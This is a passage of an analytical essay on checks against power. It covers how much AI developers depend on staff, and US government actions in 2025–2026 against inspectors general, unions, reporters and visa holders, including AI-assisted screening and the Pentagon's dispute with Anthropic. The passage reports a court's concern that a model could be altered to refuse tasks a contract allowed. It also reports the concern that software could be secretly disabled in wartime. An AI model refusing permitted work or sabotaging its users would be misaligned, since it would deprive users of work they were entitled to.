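The 0.8 figure is too high to use for s in the formula, because Claude writes most of that code at engineers' request, and most of those requests would stop if the engineers all stopped working. The 26% comes closer to measuring what could continue without them, but humans supervised that work too. Anthropic also notes that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and no outsider has checked the result. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a reason to favor high numbers. Still, a rise from under 1%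 to 26% in six months is hard to dismiss entirely, unless the rating standard became much looser over that time.

Even a large rise in s wouldn't necessarily weaken the staff as a whole, because AI may also make each day's work worth more. If s rises from 0.1 to 0.8 while V grows from $10 million to $50 million, the daily loss from a strike rises from $9 million to $10 million. An AI company that is growing very fast could lose as much from a walkout as before, at least for a while.

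But fewer people may be able to cause that loss, and their power then depends heavily on whether they can replace one another, as it did for the people Montesinos bribed in Peru. If a developer relied on twelve engineers and needed all of them, any one could stop the work. If any six were enough, the developer could keep the six least likely to object. It could also hire for loyalty, which is much easier with twelve people than with three thousand.

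A developer could measure its own s fairly directly by recording how much useful research its models complete over a long holiday with nobody directing them or fixing their mistakes. This measurement would be a much better guide to the staff's leverage than the share of code a model has written.

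## The United States government and its checks, 2025 to 2026

An AI developer that wants a more obedient staff has to hire and dismiss people within the law, but a government can also try to change the law, or break it and see whether the courts stop it. Between January 2025 and late 2026, President Trump's second administration acted against official watchdogs, federal employees' unions, reporters and an AI company, mostly through dismissals, executive orders and its control of money and buildings. AI mattered mainly where officials wanted to monitor more people than their staff could check by hand.

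| Step | Date | Main court rulings | Part AI played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of at least 17 inspectors general | January 2025 | Unlawful, but the judge reinstated nobody (September 2025) | None known |
| Exclusion of the Associated Press from small White House events | February 2025 | An appeals court allowed it while the case continued (June 2025) | None known |
| Dismissal of two trade commissioners | March 2025 | The Supreme Court upheld it (June 2026) | None known |
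| End of collective bargaining at many agencies | March 2025 | Two appeals courts let it take effect while lawsuits continued (May and August 2025) | None known |
| New rules for Pentagon press badges | October 2025 | A judge struck down key parts, and the Pentagon said it would appeal (March 2026) | None known |
| Screening of visa holders' online speech | From March 2025 | Three unions' lawsuit can go ahead (October 2026) | Unions say software searches and sorts posts |
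| Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | March 2026 | A judge struck down one designation (August 2026), and an appeals court upheld another (September 2026) | The dispute concerned the use of an AI model |

### Inspectors general and independent agencies

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments and report to both Congress and the department head. On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed at least 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". A 2022 law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had plainly broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later.

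The law entitled inspectors general to a month's delay before dismissal and an explanation, which is weak protection for someone investigating the government. Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, lost his job in February 2025, one day after his office reported that staff cuts had made it much harder to keep track of $8.2 billion in aid. In October, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general across the government and accused them of corruption and partisanship. It released some of the money after two senior Republican senators objected.

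Members of many regulatory agencies used to have stronger protection. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and allowed presidents to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could dismiss them, overturning a 1935 precedent.

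Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to the voters. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and said it would let a president defy the laws he is supposed to carry out. Roberts has a point about regulators in general, since voters have little control over an official if no one they elect can dismiss him. But an official who has to please the president can't do much to restrain him.

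The ruling reaches well beyond the FTC, which is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The old precedent also protected the National Labor Relations Board, which referees disputes between unions and private employers, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal staff, according to Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter*. When Trump removed one member of the labour board in January 2025, it had too few members left to decide cases for most of the year. However, on the day of the *Slaughter* ruling, the court let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her post while she fights her own dismissal.

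The decision also limits how Congress could design a public auditor for AI. If the auditor could punish developers, the president could probably dismiss its head at will. Congress could instead copy the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and whose head the president can't dismiss alone. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that such an official can't carry out the law, so an AI auditor of this kind could examine developers and publish its findings, but couldn't fine them.

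### Federal unions

On 27 March 2025 Trump ended collective bargaining at more than a dozen departments and agencies, where unions represented roughly a million people. A 1978 law lets a president exclude agencies that mainly do intelligence, investigative or national security work. Trump applied it to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which mostly runs hospitals, and to the Environmental Protection Agency. The White House said unions could obstruct work that mattered to national security. But it also complained in its fact sheet that some unions had "declared war" on Trump's agenda, and the order exempted police and firefighters. The unions argue that he was punishing them for opposing him.

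Judges in Washington and San Francisco blocked the order, but appeals courts let it take effect in May and August 2025 while the cases continued. The Washington appeals court relied partly on the administration's instruction that agencies should not cancel union contracts until the litigation ended. Veterans Affairs cancelled most of its union contracts that August. In a related case, Judge Marsha Pechman found that airport security screeners' unions would probably win their claim that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had cancelled their contract without notice, Courthouse News reports.

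The unions lost money as well as legal protection. Agencies stopped deducting union dues from pay, and the largest federal union, the American Federation of Government Employees, soon announced that it would lay off more than half its staff. Many members then arranged to pay the union directly. In December 2025, after supporters used a petition to force a vote, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restore bargaining by 231 to 195, with 20 Republicans in favour. The bill still needed the Senate's approval, and Trump could veto it.

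### Reporters at the White House and the Pentagon

In February 2025 the White House began excluding the Associated Press from the Oval Office and other small events, after the agency kept using the name Gulf of Mexico for what Trump had renamed the Gulf of America. Officials said entry to the president's office was a privilege, while the agency said they were punishing it for its choice of words. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in April that the White House could not exclude the agency because of its viewpoint while admitting other reporters. In June an appeals court let the White House keep excluding the agency from the smallest spaces during the case. The White House had meanwhile begun choosing which reporters attend small events, as the correspondents' association had done for decades.

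The Pentagon's new rules for press badges, announced in September 2025, allowed it to treat reporters as a security risk if they sought information that officials had not approved for release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the rules would protect secrets. Critics said asking officials for unapproved information is a large part of a reporter's job. Nearly every major news organisation, including Fox News, refused to accept the rules, and in October dozens of reporters handed in their badges. *The New York Times* sued in December. Judge Paul Friedman struck down key parts of the rules in March 2026, and the Pentagon responded by closing the area where reporters had long worked.

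Without their badges, reporters were less likely to meet officials by chance, but they could still reach their sources. In November 2025, six weeks after its reporters left the building, *The Washington Post* revealed that American forces had carried out a second strike on a suspected drug boat and killed survivors of the first. The story depended on people who were willing to talk, so a government that wanted to stop such stories would gain more by identifying those people than by keeping reporters out of the building.

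### Watching federal staff

Software that reads employees' messages could help find leakers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. The report relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has shown publicly that an employee lost a job because of such a search. Homeland Security used polygraph tests, which are about a century old, to look for leakers.

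Employees can't see what the software is reading, so one who believes the report may stop writing to a reporter or a union official even if the report is wrong. She has more reason to worry when she knows that her union can no longer bargain for her and that the president can dismiss the board that would hear her appeal.

### Three unions and the screening of visa holders

The best evidence on monitoring and associations comes from a lawsuit that the United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) filed on 16 October 2025. The unions accuse the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security of searching foreigners' online speech for views the government dislikes, then using immigration law to threaten or punish people who hold them. The UAW represents factory workers and about 120,000 people in higher education,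 and the CWA and AFT also have many members at universities.

The government says the screening is meant to protect security and combat antisemitism. Two orders from January 2025 directed officials to keep out foreigners who planned attacks or spread "hateful ideology", and to act against antisemitic harassment. By June 2025, student and exchange visa applicants had to make their social media profiles public. In December the State Department extended the checks to skilled workers on H-1B visas, and in March 2026 it announced that more categories would follow. The immigration service also began to count antisemitic activity online against applicants.

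People were already afraid by then. In March 2025, masked immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, near her home in Massachusetts. The government had revoked her visa after she co-wrote an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. She spent about six weeks in detention before a judge released her.

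The unions surveyed their members about the effects. The government's lawyers set out the results, without accepting them as true, in Clayton and Jude (2026), *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*.

| Union | Respondents who already knew of the monitoring | Of these, changed their social media activity | Noncitizen respondents who did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
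| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

Across the three unions, 844 people said they had changed what they did online, and only 264 of them identified as noncitizens. The government can't deport citizens, but many have foreign relatives, colleagues or students. Among the AFT members who changed their behaviour, 270 feared scrutiny of themselves or people close to them, and 122 of those mentioned international students. People most often cut back on criticising the Trump administration or Israel, or on expressing support for Palestinians.

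The unions also claim in the lawsuit that members withdrew from union work. The Intercept (2025) reports that some stopped signing public statements, joining group chats or serving in leadership roles, and that some stayed away from a union election. AFT members said they went to fewer meetings and protests. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions in court, one member was too frightened to report that an employer had withheld wages. If that is right, the monitoring protected an employer who had nothing to do with immigration policy. The unions also spent money on an immigration lawyer and on training members to protect their accounts.

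This is a case of atomisation in a country where unions remain legal. Members could still meet, vote and complain, but some decided it was safer not to. The unions' evidence relates more directly to how surveillance affects associations than the Chinese data on unrest do.

The evidence has weaknesses too. Members chose whether to answer, and those with strong feelings about the monitoring were probably more likely to do so. The AFT received 1,655 answers from its 1.8 million members. The most frightened members may also not have wanted to describe their fears in a survey. Most of the percentages concern social media, and the one clear figure for union activity is much smaller. Of the 126 CWA members, 12 (about 10%) had changed or reduced their union activity. The unions could strengthen their case by comparing attendance, election turnout and complaints before and after March 2025, in branches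 with many noncitizens and in branches with few.

The government's lawyers argue that the unions have wrongly presented separate actions by different agencies as a single programme. They also argue that challenges to deportation belong in the immigration courts, and that people can't sue just because they fear surveillance. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a similar case about the army's monitoring of civilian protesters, because the protesters had shown only that the monitoring discouraged them from speaking. Hasan, Poirot and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, reply for the unions that members are already under surveillance because of their opinions and have received threats, and that both are harms in themselves.

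On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case go ahead, according to EFF (2026). He has not decided whether the programme exists as the unions describe it or whether it is illegal. A judge considering a request like the government's generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiffs a right to sue.

*The Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, and two foreign students have brought a similar case, which a federal court in California has also refused to dismiss. The paper says foreign staff turned down assignments about the war in Gaza because they feared for their visas. A newspaper can lose reporters this way without losing its licence, income or readers.

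### How much of the screening needed AI

The unions allege in their complaint that the government uses AI tools from outside companies, and that these tools capture more speech than people could read. FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs* quotes the complaint as making the second claim "on information and belief", which means the unions think it is true but don't yet have proof. Now that the case can continue, the unions may be able to demand records that would show how the tools work.

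The best-known arrests needed little or no AI, and a determined government could have done the research behind them in 1985 with newspaper clippings. The government says in its brief that no surveillance technology or screening programme identified the three permanent residents whose cases the unions describe. In a separate trial in Boston in 2025, an immigration official testified that analysts had checked about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists critics of Israel. They wrote reports on 100 to 200 people.

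The immigration service reported 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 financial year, or about 50 per working day, which a modest office could handle without AI. Checking all of the about 55 million people with American visas, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 18 million hours, or a year's work for about 9,000 people. Software that could pick out a few thousand accounts for officers to read would make such a review practical. The government denies that it reviews the social media of every visa holder.

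AI could therefore make the threat believable to far more people. A student who saw Öztürk's arrest might think she was safe because she had never written an article. But if she believes software reads everyone's posts, she may delete a comment that no official would otherwise have found. The arrests and the threat of deportation still cause most of the fear, and the surveys can't show how much AI adds.

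### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the administration also clashed with Anthropic, whose model, Claude, it wanted to use. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 and in September asked for it to be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court filing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

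The limit could matter even though the department said it had no interest in unlawful surveillance, because American agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of personal data, such as records of where a phone has been. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI could assemble these separate records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and for very large numbers of people. He also said that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human.

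Talks collapsed in February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and on 4 March the department gave notice that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. The department issued the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

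In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the department had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She saw no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depended on what the company did, not why. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

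Her distinction seems important. An army has good reason to fear a supplier that might secretly disable its software during a war, but much less reason to fear one that states its terms before the sale, because the army can then buy from somebody else. If an open refusal counts as a security risk, other companies may decide not to set limits.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In a November interview quoted by Freedom Bunker (2026),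 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and complained that it banned the use of Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. Those bans are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes.

### Why a company could refuse, and why that worries critics

Anthropic could refuse because it had supports that the inspectors general lacked. The president couldn't dismiss Amodei the way he could dismiss an inspector by email. Most of the company's income came from customers other than the department, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. It could pay for lawsuits in two courts. It also controlled Claude, which the department wanted and which American forces reportedly kept using in the war with Iran after the talks had failed.

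The department objects to this arrangement partly on democratic grounds. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's terms of service, and the next company to refuse an order might do so for a reason voters dislike. Anthropic also trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. People who rely on it to restrain the government would have little protection if the company became the danger, or if the two reconciled. Anthropic signed the White House Accord with Trump four days after losing in the appeals court.

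Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic in court but don't want it to have this role either. Matthew Guariglia of EFF argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company. He blames Congress for failing to pass laws that would protect it. Judge Lin's ruling doesn't provide that protection, because she left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are protected speech.

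Competition makes a refusal like Anthropic's easier to get around, because the Defense Department needs only one capable supplier to agree. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order to stop using Claude. OpenAI said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance, but the published terms also allowed "all lawful purposes", and critics doubted that the limits added much to existing law.

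Anthropic's limit would also have done little for the members in the unions' lawsuit. It applied to the Defense Department's surveillance of Americans, while the State Department and Homeland Security screen visa holders. A law against screening people for their political opinions could cover every agency and supplier and protect foreign students as well as citizens.
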